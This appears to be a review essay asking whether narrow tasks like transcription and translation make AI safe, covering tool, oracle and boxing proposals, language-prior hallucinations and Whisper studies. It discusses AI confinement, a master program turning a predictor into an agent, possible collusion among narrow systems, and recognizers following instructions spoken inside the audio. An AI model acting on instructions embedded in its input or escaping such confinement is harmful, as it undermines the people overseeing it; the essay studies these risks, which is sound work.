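# Does a Narrow Task Limit What an AI Model Does? Evidence from Transcription, Document Reading, Translation and Summarization

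## Why a narrow task was thought to make an AI safe

In transcription, document reading, translation and summarization, an AI system takes in material and gives it back in another form. A transcription system turns recorded speech into text, a document reader copies the text from a scan or photograph of a page, a translator puts a text into another language, and a summarizer shortens a text. Some writers on the dangers of very capable AI have found such tasks reassuring, because a system that only translates, however well, seems to have no reason to do anything else. On this view, an AI of almost any ability might be safe if its makers kept it to such tasks.

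These tasks were thought safe because they leave an AI little to decide. If a speaker says "the meeting is on Tuesday", the transcript should read "the meeting is on Tuesday", regardless of anyone's opinions. Copying a page similarly means reproducing the letters on it, including any misspellings. Translation leaves more to decide, since one French sentence can have several good English versions, but the translator does not choose what the sentence means. Summarizing leaves the most to decide, because two careful readers of a twenty-page report will keep different points, though neither may add a point that the report lacks.

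A task is input-bound when the input alone should determine the correct output. Transcription is fully input-bound. Summarization is loosely input-bound, because the source determines what a summary may include but not what it must include.

### How the systems write, and what can go wrong

Many current systems for these tasks write their output with a language model, or with a component that works in much the same way. A language model is a program that takes some text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until it picks a special token that marks the end. To translate "Le chat dort", it might write "The", "cat", "is" and "sleeping" in turn, choosing each word based on the French and the English already written.

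The prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it. For translation, it often contains an instruction, such as "translate this into English", followed by the passage to translate. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of a chosen task, such as many sentences paired with their translations. Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside the model that determine its predictions, while a prompt changes only the text the model starts from.

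Injected content is anything in the output that the input does not support, whatever the cause. Suppose a patient says "I stopped taking the tablets" and the written record reads "stopped taking the tablets because of nausea". The last three words are injected content. They are also a hallucination, the usual name for fluent injected content that reads as if it came from the input. Stray symbols in the middle of the record would be injected content but not a hallucination, because no reader would mistake them for something the patient said.

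### Boxes, oracles and tools

Writers on AI risk were discussing how to confine an AI before today's language models existed. They feared a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, with goals its designers had got slightly wrong. The simplest response is boxing, which means cutting the machine off from every route to the world except a chosen output channel, such as a screen. An oracle AI acts on the world only by answering questions. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the main scholarly treatment of the idea, examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that even this narrow approach was hard to make safe.

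A tool AI is a system that computes results and displays them for people to use, and has no aims of its own. Boxing guards against aims that a machine may have, and a tool, if this description is right, has none. A translation program on a sealed computer, with a person reading the screen, seems to fit all of these descriptions. It has one output channel, responds only when someone gives it a text, and has no evident purpose beyond translating that text.

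### Karnofsky's route planner

The case for tools took shape in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend donations to that institute. The Singularity Institute wanted researchers to work out how to give a superintelligence goals that match what humans want before anyone built one. Karnofsky objected that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent.

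Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. A user who dislikes it can change the settings, look at another route or ignore the result. Karnofsky argued that the program has no reason to trick anybody because it isn't driven by a goal, though he granted that one could fit a mathematical goal to its behaviour after the fact, as with any behaviour.

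Karnofsky then wrote the distinction as two sets of instructions. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data they have. The agent then takes that action, while the tool reports it in a form a person can follow, along with the intermediate results it would probably bring about and the other actions that scored well. On this account, the intelligence is in the calculation, and a programmer who can separate the calculation from the execution can leave the execution out. Karnofsky thought that nearly all modern software allowed this separation. For example, IBM's quiz program Watson could speak its answers on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily list its best candidate answers with a score for each.

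Karnofsky considered the objection that scoring actions well may require more data, and that gathering data is itself a way of acting on the world. He answered that a tool treats its data as fixed. If more data would help, it can report what to collect and why, and people can decide whether to collect it. He also distinguished tools from oracles. He read discussions of oracles as describing either an agent with its own aims that people held captive, or an agent whose designers had somehow given it the wish to answer helpfully. A tool had no wishes. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer highest, but he saw no reason to expect it to manipulate people deliberately.

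A year earlier he had discussed the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the record of their call and emails, gives a more exact version of his claim. The proposed machine is a two-line program. One line passes some data and a hypothetical action to a function that predicts the consequences, and the other prints the prediction. Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program to it. The master could repeatedly query the system for which packets to send to the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send them. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects it to the car, which is neither easy nor tempting. Yet he agreed that a very good predictor would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever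 they wanted. His claim of safety therefore covered the machine's own behavior but not what its owners might do with it.

### Drexler's translator

K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, chose an example that, unlike a route planner, does not recommend an action. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), a talk he gave at a London conference, described a translator that knows everything about history, chemistry and human motives, because that knowledge improves its translations. Formally, he said, it is a function from character strings to character strings. It takes in one text, returns another, and does the same with the next. He did not think such a system was an agent, even though it would work at a superintelligent level.

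The long report that followed, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), argues that advanced AI will probably arrive as a large collection of services, each performing some task, and that nobody needs to build a single all-purpose agent to get the benefits. Its main example is translation, which it calls a "bounded, episodic, sequence-to-sequence task". Bounded means that the job has limited scope, time and resources. Episodic means that each job starts and finishes by itself. Sequence-to-sequence is the engineers' term for turning one string of symbols into another.

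Drexler thought that keeping a powerful translation system ignorant would not work as a way to make it safe. Knowledge of psychology, philosophy, geophysics and engineering all improve translation, so developers have every incentive to supply it. He pointed to a neural translator that Google had trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs. One version, with 278 million parameters, handled twelve language pairs. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages produced similar internal patterns, which he took as a sign that the system represented meaning in a form largely independent of any one language. He expected the knowledge in translation systems to grow without any obvious limit.

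Drexler argued that the limit came instead from optimization, the process by which developers adjust a system until it scores well on some measure. If the measure rewards good translations and penalizes computation, then every ability that does not help with translation lowers the score. Optimization would therefore focus computation solely on applying the system's knowledge to translating. He compared this to engineers perfecting a race car, which ends up unable to carry a busload of passengers. In the same way, he wrote, an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path". Drexler concluded that stronger optimization makes a system narrower when its task is bounded and its use of resources and side effects are penalized, whereas many writers had assumed that stronger optimization makes an AI more dangerous.

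Drexler also responded to Bostrom, who had proposed that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. Drexler argued that this applies only to goals that reach into the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, so once the sentence is done, it has no use for survival or extra computers, however intelligent it becomes.

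This result also didn't require anyone to write down a definition of translation. In Drexler's account, the training examples, the scoring measure and the limits on resources together define the task. He expected the same to be true of a wide range of other tasks, but left open how many.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in *Book Review*, published on Slate Star Codex in August 2019. He wrote that a superintelligent Google Translate might know hundreds of languages and carry complicated puns from one to another, "but in the end, it would just be a translation app." It would not want to take over the world, or even to translate better than it already did. He also argued that asking a service for running election campaigns to design a rocket would be like asking Photoshop to run a spreadsheet.

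Alexander had doubts. He wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services, and whether very capable thinking is possible without agency, since people constantly choose what to look at and which question to take up next as they think. Readers referred him to critics of tool AI, including the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the essayist Gwern, and he reached no firm view.

### The idea in recent proposals

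Researchers still propose narrow tasks as a way to make AI safer, though their reasons vary. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) write that developers can restrict an AI by training it on a limited dataset for a specific task and by limiting the actions open to it. This makes the AI safer mostly because a system with few abilities is less likely to escape control. Their position is more cautious than Drexler's, which allows a translator to know everything. They also warn that some risk remains even in narrow systems and that several such systems might collude.

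*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an engineering reason why a narrow task could make an AI safe. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and may negotiate new meeting times by email. This agent plainly acts on the world, but because its job is narrow, people can say precisely what it must never do. That is very difficult for an agent that might be asked for anything.

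*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) keeps Karnofsky's separation of calculating from acting. Its design has a predictor, which must stay honest and have no aims, and a surrounding program that may search databases or run code under explicit rules. The predictor receives search results only as information. The program may use a tool only to make the answer to the current question more accurate, and training must not teach the predictor to use the searches to influence events.

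### The argument in four premises

Neither Karnofsky, Drexler nor Alexander lists the steps of a general argument that narrow tasks are safe. Their claims do fit together into one, however, and it has four premises:

1. The input settles the correct output.
2. Optimizing a system for the task focuses the system on the task.
3. What goes wrong is an error of quality and nothing more.
4. The system affects the world only through an output that people read.

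If all these premises hold, an AI of any ability can transcribe or translate safely, because it has nothing to decide and no spare abilities to use for anything else. Its remaining faults are those of ordinary software, and they affect the world only when a person acts on the output. Even if one premise fails, another may limit the harm. A system that sometimes strayed from its task might still do little harm if a person checked every line, and sending output straight to another machine might be tolerable if the output was always correct.

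The premise that the input determines the correct output is a claim about tasks. Drexler's description of translation as a function from strings to strings does not establish it alone, because a program that answers every text with the same poem is also such a function. The premise holds only if the correct string depends solely on the source. Ordinary mistakes are not evidence against this, since calling a transcript wrong assumes that there was a right one. Silence is not a counterexample either, because its correct transcript is an empty one. The relevant evidence is inputs that leave a real choice open when the system must still write something. The Turkish pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it", and an isolated sentence may not help an English translator choose. A smudged figure on an invoice poses the same difficulty if the system has no way to mark it as unreadable. For summaries,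 the relevant evidence is whether competent people disagree about what to include, and whether the disagreement changes what a reader would do.

Drexler's claim about focus is the easiest to test, because he made a firm prediction that abilities far from a system's task "will be reliably absent". Anyone can test this by giving a translator something other than ordinary prose. If it answers a question that it should have translated, as Google Translate did for some users in 2026, the ability to answer questions was not absent. However, the prediction only concerns systems that developers have optimized for a bounded task, with a penalty for wasted computation. A general-purpose model with an instruction to translate in its prompt has not gone through that process, so its lapses are weak evidence about a system that has. To interpret any failure, we therefore need to know how the developers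 held the model to its task. If adapting a general model is cheaper than training a dedicated translator, developers may never apply the optimization pressure that Drexler relied on.

The severity of an error is a poor test of the premise about errors of quality. Drexler's picture, as Slate Star Codex reports it, includes "normal bugs" that testing misses and that could bring down an aircraft. Such a bug is an error of quality however many people it kills, because the system did its job badly and better engineering would make the fault rarer. Karnofsky made the same distinction when he separated misinterpretation from trickery. Evidence against the premise would have to show errors of a different kind. They might consistently lean toward an outcome that the model favours across many unrelated inputs. An outsider might be able to produce them at will by planting words in the material. Or they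 might persist, and become harder to notice, as the systems improve. A single wrong word is seldom enough to tell such errors from plain inaccuracy, so the useful studies compare many outputs or deliberately vary the input.

The premise about human readers is based on Karnofsky's example of a user who looks at the map and decides whether to take the route. Testing it partly means finding out whether the output goes to a person or into other software that acts on it, as in Tallinn's example of the master program. It also means finding out whether the reader can notice an error. A driver can look out of the window and see that the road is closed, but someone who needs a translation usually cannot read the original, and someone who asks for a summary has usually decided not to. The premise would be much weaker if readers regularly acted on injected content because they could not recognize it,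 or if the recording or page that could have exposed the error was no longer available when they needed it.

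## How a model can write what its input does not contain

Transcription can be described as a mathematical function, because each recording x has one correct transcript, f(x). Given a recording x, a language model instead assigns a probability, p(y|x), to every text y it could write. Training should move most of the probability onto f(x). Where training has fallen short, the model writes some other text, by the same process and often just as fluently.

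The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|y₁, x) · … = ∏ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

The probability of an output text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input and the tokens already written. For "Le chat dort", a translation model might give "The" a probability of 0.9, then "cat" 0.95, "is" 0.6, "sleeping" 0.9 and the end marker 0.95. Multiplying these gives "The cat is sleeping" a probability of about 44%. The other 56% is spread over all other texts, including good translations such as "The cat sleeps" and bad ones such as "The cat is hungry".

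Because each factor depends on the earlier tokens, a model learns which words tend to follow which, even if its only job is to write down sounds. Some older speech recognizers instead used a method called CTC, which predicts a symbol for each short slice of audio and treats the predictions as independent of each other. *Advances in Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2017) describes the alternative, in which each prediction depends on the previous ones, so the recognizer can learn language as well as sound. It learns a language prior, an expectation of what text is likely before it looks at the input.

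The same dependence can make one mistake lead to more, because a wrong token becomes part of the context for the next one. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio in a set of recordings. Repetition loops accounted for 86% of the insertions by a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, but for under 2% of those by a recognizer without a language model.

### Why almost any text remains possible

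At each step the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u)

A softmax computes each token's probability by dividing the exponential of its score by the sum of the exponentials for the whole vocabulary. Exponentials are always positive, so apart from rounding inside the computer, no token has a probability of exactly zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. A model that transcribes phone calls therefore has some probability of writing a sonnet, though usually an extremely small one. The part of a model that writes this way is an open-ended decoder, because it can in principle write any text.

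Developers can remove the randomness by making the program always pick the most probable token. The system is then a function from strings to strings, like Drexler's translator, but it matches f only on inputs where training succeeded.

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) examined whether training could remove an output altogether. They proved that for several common designs, including transformers, the type of network behind GPT models, any output has some input that produces it for almost every setting of the network's internal numbers. "Almost every" means that a setting drawn at random would have zero probability of being an exception. The result does not depend on how developers trained the network.

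The theorem proves only that such inputs exist. Finding one may take more computation than anyone has, and the input may not resemble any recording or page, because the mathematics treats inputs as lists of real numbers. The theorem also covers only outputs, while Drexler's prediction was about abilities. A translator might print a driving route when given some strange input without being able to plan one. Still, the training of a model of this kind is not enough to show that it could never write a given text.

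Long outputs are also harder to get entirely right. Training reduces the average error per token, but *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee that any particular long text will be perfect. If a model copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will copy a 1,000-token document without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

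### Prior and evidence

So far this explains why a model can write unsupported text, but not which unsupported text it will prefer. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, helps with that:

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) · p(y)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The term p(y) is the language prior, and p(x|y) is the likelihood, which measures how well the text accounts for the input. In transcription, the likelihood is the probability of hearing this sound if someone had spoken these words.

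Consider a clip containing a faint hiss and no speech. Its correct transcript is empty. Suppose a recognizer learned from online videos, whose subtitles often end with "Thanks for watching". Its prior might then be 0.2 for an empty transcript and 0.6 for that line, with the remaining 0.2 on texts that do not fit the hiss at all. The hiss itself is weak evidence, because it could be hiding a quiet voice. Let its likelihood be 0.010 if nobody spoke and 0.008 if somebody said the line. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

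- Empty transcript: 0.010 × 0.2 = 0.0020
- "Thanks for watching": 0.008 × 0.6 = 0.0048

The invented line gets 0.0048 out of a total of 0.0068, or about 71%. It wins even though the sound fits silence slightly better.

Stronger evidence reverses the result. If the clip is completely silent, the likelihood of the line might fall to 0.0001. Its product is 0.00006, and the empty transcript becomes the more probable output, at 97%. The prior favours the line by three to one, so the audio must favour silence by more than three to one to overcome it. Injected content should therefore be most common where the input is faint, blurred or missing. Whisper does write such closing lines for recordings without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) attributes this to a decoder that can still assign a high probability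 to fluent text when the acoustic evidence is weak.

A network does not literally carry out this calculation. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayes' rule to describe the problem that a language model has to solve, and states that the model may reach its answer without separating prior from likelihood. In some speech recognizers, though, researchers can run something close to the prior by itself. *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) applies the same split to a recognizer's output and calls the prior the recognizer's "internal language model". *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) states that one common type of decoder works exactly like an ordinary language model when engineers cut off the audio.

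McCoy and colleagues tested the idea on tasks with only one right answer, where the answer's probability should not matter. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode sentences in which every letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet. It got 51% right when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Its mistakes were often plausible words. When it decoded "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", it wrote "Annabeth" instead of "Annathon" and "Prophetic" instead of "Copyright". They suggest that the model has an imperfect grasp of the cipher, so several answers seem possible and the prior determines which one it gives. Training later models to reason step by step improved results but did not remove the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), OpenAI's o1 scored between 47% and 92% on ciphers, depending on how probable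 the answer was.

A more direct test came in November 2026. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, gave vision-language models, which take images as well as text, pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where most people would expect a parrot. They measured each model's prior by asking for the answer without the picture. Then they blurred the picture or added noise, and recorded whether the model went with the picture or the prior. Bayes' rule predicts that the two influences should add up on a logarithmic scale, so they fitted this equation:

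log-odds that the picture wins = a · log(clarity) − b · (strength of prior) + c

Clarity and prior strength both had a measurable effect in ten of the eleven models in the main comparison, and their effects added up in this way. But together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases. The prior-and-evidence account therefore predicts the direction of a model's errors more reliably than it predicts any single error. The models were completing statements about pictures, so the result applies to transcription only by analogy.

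Some copying errors have a different cause. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made of two symbols, such as 0 and 1. All three failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50%. The researchers traced the failures to how these models track their position in the text. A model seems to look for an earlier stretch of text that resembles what it has just written and copy whatever followed it. When the source is repetitive, several earlier stretches match. Accuracy fell as the strings became more repetitive. A new way of encoding position let small models copy strings hundreds of times longer than any in their training. This is an ordinary engineering fault with an engineering remedy, as we would expect from the premise about errors of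 quality.

### Measuring how much the output depends on the input

Since a wrong word can come from the prior or from a misreading, it helps to measure grounding, the degree to which each piece of output depends on the input. The usual method compares a token's probability with and without the input:

gain = log p(token | input, earlier text) − log p(token | earlier text)

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, apply this to models that read scanned pages. They have a model transcribe a page, then feed it its own transcription twice, once with the image and once without, and record the probability of every token each time. Suppose a receipt shows a total of 47.20. The model might give "47" a probability of 0.9 with the image and 0.002 without it, a gain of about 6.1 in natural log probability. It might give "your" in "Thank you for your purchase" a probability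 of 0.99 with the image and 0.9 without it, a gain of only about 0.1, because the model can guess the word from the text before it.

The size of the gain therefore does not prove whether a token is correct. If a smudge makes the 7 look like a 1, the image itself leads the model to write "41", and the gain may be large even though the number is wrong. For this reason, Karamolegkou and colleagues compare types of error with each other and leave out the correct tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Even so, their results varied between models and between Greek and Arabic.

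By Bayes' rule, the gain for a whole text equals log p(x|y) − log p(x), so for a given input it ranks candidate texts only by their likelihood, p(x|y). In the hissing clip, the correct, empty transcript ranks first with a gain of 0.39, ahead of "Thanks for watching" at 0.16, which the model would have chosen. Several methods use the gain to change what a model writes. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) switches to scoring tokens by their gain when the summarizer is uncertain, and *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) gives extra weight throughout to tokens that the source makes more probable.

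But a system cannot simply discard its prior. "Their" and "there" sound the same, so it needs knowledge of language to choose between them. In *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a recognizer choose tokens only by their fit to the audio. Its word error rate on normal speech rose by more than 600 percentage points. The rate can exceed 100% because it counts extra words. The method that worked considers only tokens that the model rates at least 55% as probable as its top choice, and picks the one that best fits the audio. When the input is unclear, a model also uses the wide knowledge that Drexler considered necessary for good translation to fill in plausible words.

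The measure has practical limits too. It requires the probabilities of individual tokens, so *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reports a version of it only for open-source models. For the others, it counts how often a model that answered wrongly without the image gives the same answer with it. The run without input is also artificial. *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022) warns that replacing the audio with zeros can give an inaccurate estimate of the prior when the speech comes from an unfamiliar domain.

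### How much room the task and the channel leave

Information theory measures choice in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. The recording determines a perfect transcript, so the transcript adds no information beyond the audio and the task leaves zero bits of choice. If the output channel accepts any text and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each token can carry log₂(50,000), or about 15.6 bits. A 100-token output can then carry about 1,561 bits, enough to pick out one text from roughly 10⁴⁷⁰.

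This figure is an upper limit on what the channel could carry, and doesn't measure what a model does with it. It does show that a task can be narrow even when its channel is not. The transcription program on a sealed computer has a task that leaves it no choice, but its screen can display anything. A channel that accepts only "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit, however capable the machine behind it, and a field for eight digits carries at most about 27 bits.

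Looser tasks, such as translation and summarization, allow more than one correct output. If a sentence has 1,000 equally good translations, the choice among them can carry about 10 bits of information, and the choices across 100 such sentences can carry about 1,000 bits. A system could make those choices on any grounds, and a reviewer who looked only for mistranslations would find nothing wrong. The premise that the input determines the output is therefore false for these tasks, though the choice among correct outputs can carry far less information than the channel allows.

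### Four ways to hold a model to its task

Developers can restrict a model to a task by instructing it, training it, limiting the form of its output, or checking the output afterwards. These methods differ in what they could guarantee, even if they worked perfectly.

A request changes the probabilities, often greatly, but leaves them all above zero. It is also text in the same prompt as the material. Xie, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, describe this arrangement in speech recognizers that use a language model. Software converts the audio into lists of numbers like those the model uses for words, and places them after the instruction in a single sequence. The model predicts the transcript from the whole sequence, so an instruction spoken in the recording can affect the output much as the developer's instruction does. Kuang and colleagues describe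 recognizers that respond to an audible "please translate" by translating.

Training can make lapses much rarer on inputs like those in the training examples without ruling them out, and their frequency may change on other inputs. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on copying and found that the failures persisted. Kuang and colleagues collected hundreds of failures in response to spoken instructions from one of the recognizers they tested, Qwen3-ASR, even though its developers had specialized it for transcription from a general model. They were looking for such failures, so the number does not measure how common they are. The failures do show that specializing a general model can leave unwanted behaviour in place, though Drexler's claim assumed a stricter optimization.

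A program can restrict the form of a model's output by setting the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescaling the rest. If the program permits only digits, the model will produce only digits, whatever the input and however the model was trained. This can guarantee the output's form, but the digits may still be wrong. Similarly, a summarizer that can only copy whole sentences from its source cannot invent a sentence, but it can leave out one that changes the meaning of the others.

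Some methods steer the output without making any text impossible. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, built a program that detects when a model has begun to copy a passage, proposes the next stretch of the source, and accepts as much of it as passes a test. Without any fine-tuning, the model produced exact copies about 35% more often than it did unaided. When the program detects no copying, the model writes as usual.

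A check that examines the finished output and blocks whatever fails can guarantee only what it can test. A program can fully verify copied text by comparing it with the original character by character, but that program could have done the copying itself. A recording usually has no correct transcript to compare with. A check is also weaker if it shares the faults of the system it examines. Whisper's software rejects transcripts using the model's estimate of the probability that a clip contains no speech, but Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala point out that this estimate comes from the same decoder that writes the text.

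Developers can combine these restrictions. An invoice reader might accept only digits in the field for the total, and a separate program might add up the individual charges and reject any total that doesn't match the sum. This check would usually catch a single misread digit, but it would miss two errors that cancel out.

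## Transcription: words written when nobody spoke

A recording without speech should have an empty transcript, so any words a speech recognizer writes for it are its own additions. Whisper often writes words for such recordings. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that Whisper's large-v3 version is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, roughly eight times as often as its nearest open rival.

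### How Whisper turns sound into text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio and matching transcripts from the internet. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows and pads shorter clips to that length. It converts each window into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency, measured every hundredth of a second. A network called the encoder turns the spectrogram into lists of numbers that represent the sound. A second network, the decoder, writes the transcript from those numbers, one token at a time.

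Whisper's decoder produces a few labels before any words. One gives the language, and another sets the task, either transcription or translation into English. At this stage the decoder also estimates the chance that nobody is speaking, by assigning a probability to a special "no speech" token.

Radford and colleagues found that this estimate was not reliable enough by itself. Their software discards a window's text only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability of the written tokens is below −1 (a typical token probability of about 37%). Suppose the decoder gives "no speech" a probability of 0.9, then writes "Thank you" with token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. The average log probability is about −0.37, which is above −1, so the software keeps the text. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*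 (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that hallucinations often pass both tests, with high token probabilities and a low no-speech probability.

Silence and noise cause errors partly because of the training data. Radford and colleagues included only some of the audio without speech that they had collected. Web transcripts also don't always match the sound, and Aparin and colleagues suggest that Whisper learned false links between noise and the text that happened to accompany it. Training transcripts caused a similar problem in the first Whisper models. Many transcripts named the speaker, so the models added speaker names that were almost always wrong. Brief fine-tuning on transcripts without names fixed this.

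Long pauses cause a related problem. The decoder has little sound to work from, but it still has the sentence it just wrote and often the text of the previous window. It can continue that text as any language model would, and a mistake in one window can then affect the next. In 2022, Radford and colleagues reported transcripts "entirely unrelated to the actual audio". They wrote that larger models misrecognized fewer words, but that errors of this kind were more persistent.

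### Invented sentences in real interviews

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often this happened in conversation. In spring 2023 they ran Whisper on 13,140 roughly sentence-long clips from AphasiaBank, an archive of recorded interviews. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes speaking difficult, and the others were a control group. They all talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures.

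The researchers expected Whisper to transcribe real words much the same way on every run, but its hallucinations to vary. They therefore transcribed each clip twice and checked by hand the clips where the two versions differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. One speaker had said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts began "Take the bread and add butter", but Whisper then added instructions to mix softened butter in a bowl in one and to dip sticks in egg wash in the other.

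The check confirmed hallucinations in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses any hallucination that is identical in both runs. Even at 1.4%, about five of the 360 ten-second clips in an hour of speech would contain hallucinations.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful. About 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% contained what they called false authority, such as thanks to viewers or a website address. In one case, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript added a "terror knife" and several killings. These percentages describe only the text, as the researchers did not track whether readers acted on it. They noted that an invented sentence might fool a reader because it can look like something the speaker said,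 whereas "orchestra violence" is an obvious mishearing of "orchestra violins".

Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the control group, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.019). Pauses may explain the difference. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, against 15% for the control group. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a hallucination were about 2.6 times as high for a clip that was all pause as for a clip with no pauses. Within each group the link was weaker. Among speakers with aphasia, clips with hallucinations averaged 42.4% pause and the others 40.6%, so pauses are a poor predictor of whether a particular clip will contain a hallucination.

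By December 2023, Whisper hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 clips. In earlier tests, 312 of 374 runs on those clips had contained hallucinations, so chance cannot explain the drop. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the drop to an update the month before. They found no comparable hallucinations when they ran the clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. That comparison favours the other services, however, because the researchers had selected clips on which Whisper failed, and another recognizer might fail on different ones.

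### What Whisper writes over noise

Audio without speech gives a cleaner test. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) collected 301,317 files of animals, machines, weather, artificial noise and silence, excluding anything labelled as speech, singing or music. Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 40.3% of them.

The ten most common outputs accounted for more than half of Whisper's hallucinations. "Thank you" made up about a quarter, and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Rarer ones included "subtitles by the amara org community" and "hello everyone welcome to my channel". These phrases are typical of online videos and their subtitles, which strongly suggests that Whisper's training data included such subtitles. The prior-and-evidence account also predicts such phrases when the sound rules out very little.

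Whisper's output depended on how long a sound lasted, and less than one might expect on what kind of sound it was. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sound files to several lengths, and Whisper wrote words for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the thirty-second versions. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths. They also added noise before or after the speech in 80 clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the transcripts when they added one second of noise and in 44.5% when they added thirty seconds.

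None of these figures is an error rate for ordinary use. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and counted the clips where it either wrote words when a detector found no voice or got stuck repeating a token. The share was 54.70% for AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips with heavy background noise, 2.94% for recorded meetings and 0.01% for carefully prepared read speech. The fault may therefore appear constantly when a recorder is left running in an empty workshop, but almost never when someone dictates into a good microphone.

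The measured hallucination rate also depends on which outputs are counted. UrbanSound8K is a set of 8,732 short clips of city noise. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, counted every clip for which large-v3 wrote any text and got 99.97%. Aparin and colleagues counted only text that survived Whisper's two-part filter and got 95.98%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded text based on the no-speech probability alone and got 76.08%. Most of the text behind the highest figure was short. In more than half of the clips, the model wrote only the word "so", and about 8.5% of the hallucinations were longer than five tokens.

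### Three repairs inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the hallucinations in the decoder's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. Each layer of the large-v3 decoder has 20 heads. The researchers switched them off one at a time, then in combinations, and found that three accounted for over 75% of the hallucinations on city noise. Switching off those three also made the transcription of real speech worse, so the researchers turned them back on and retrained only those heads, using 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts. This cut the hallucination rate from 99.97% to 15.51%, and the number of hallucinations longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91.

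Retraining the whole decoder in the same way cut the rate on noise to 0.01%, but it raised the word error rate on real speech to 100%, which is what a model would score if it wrote nothing.

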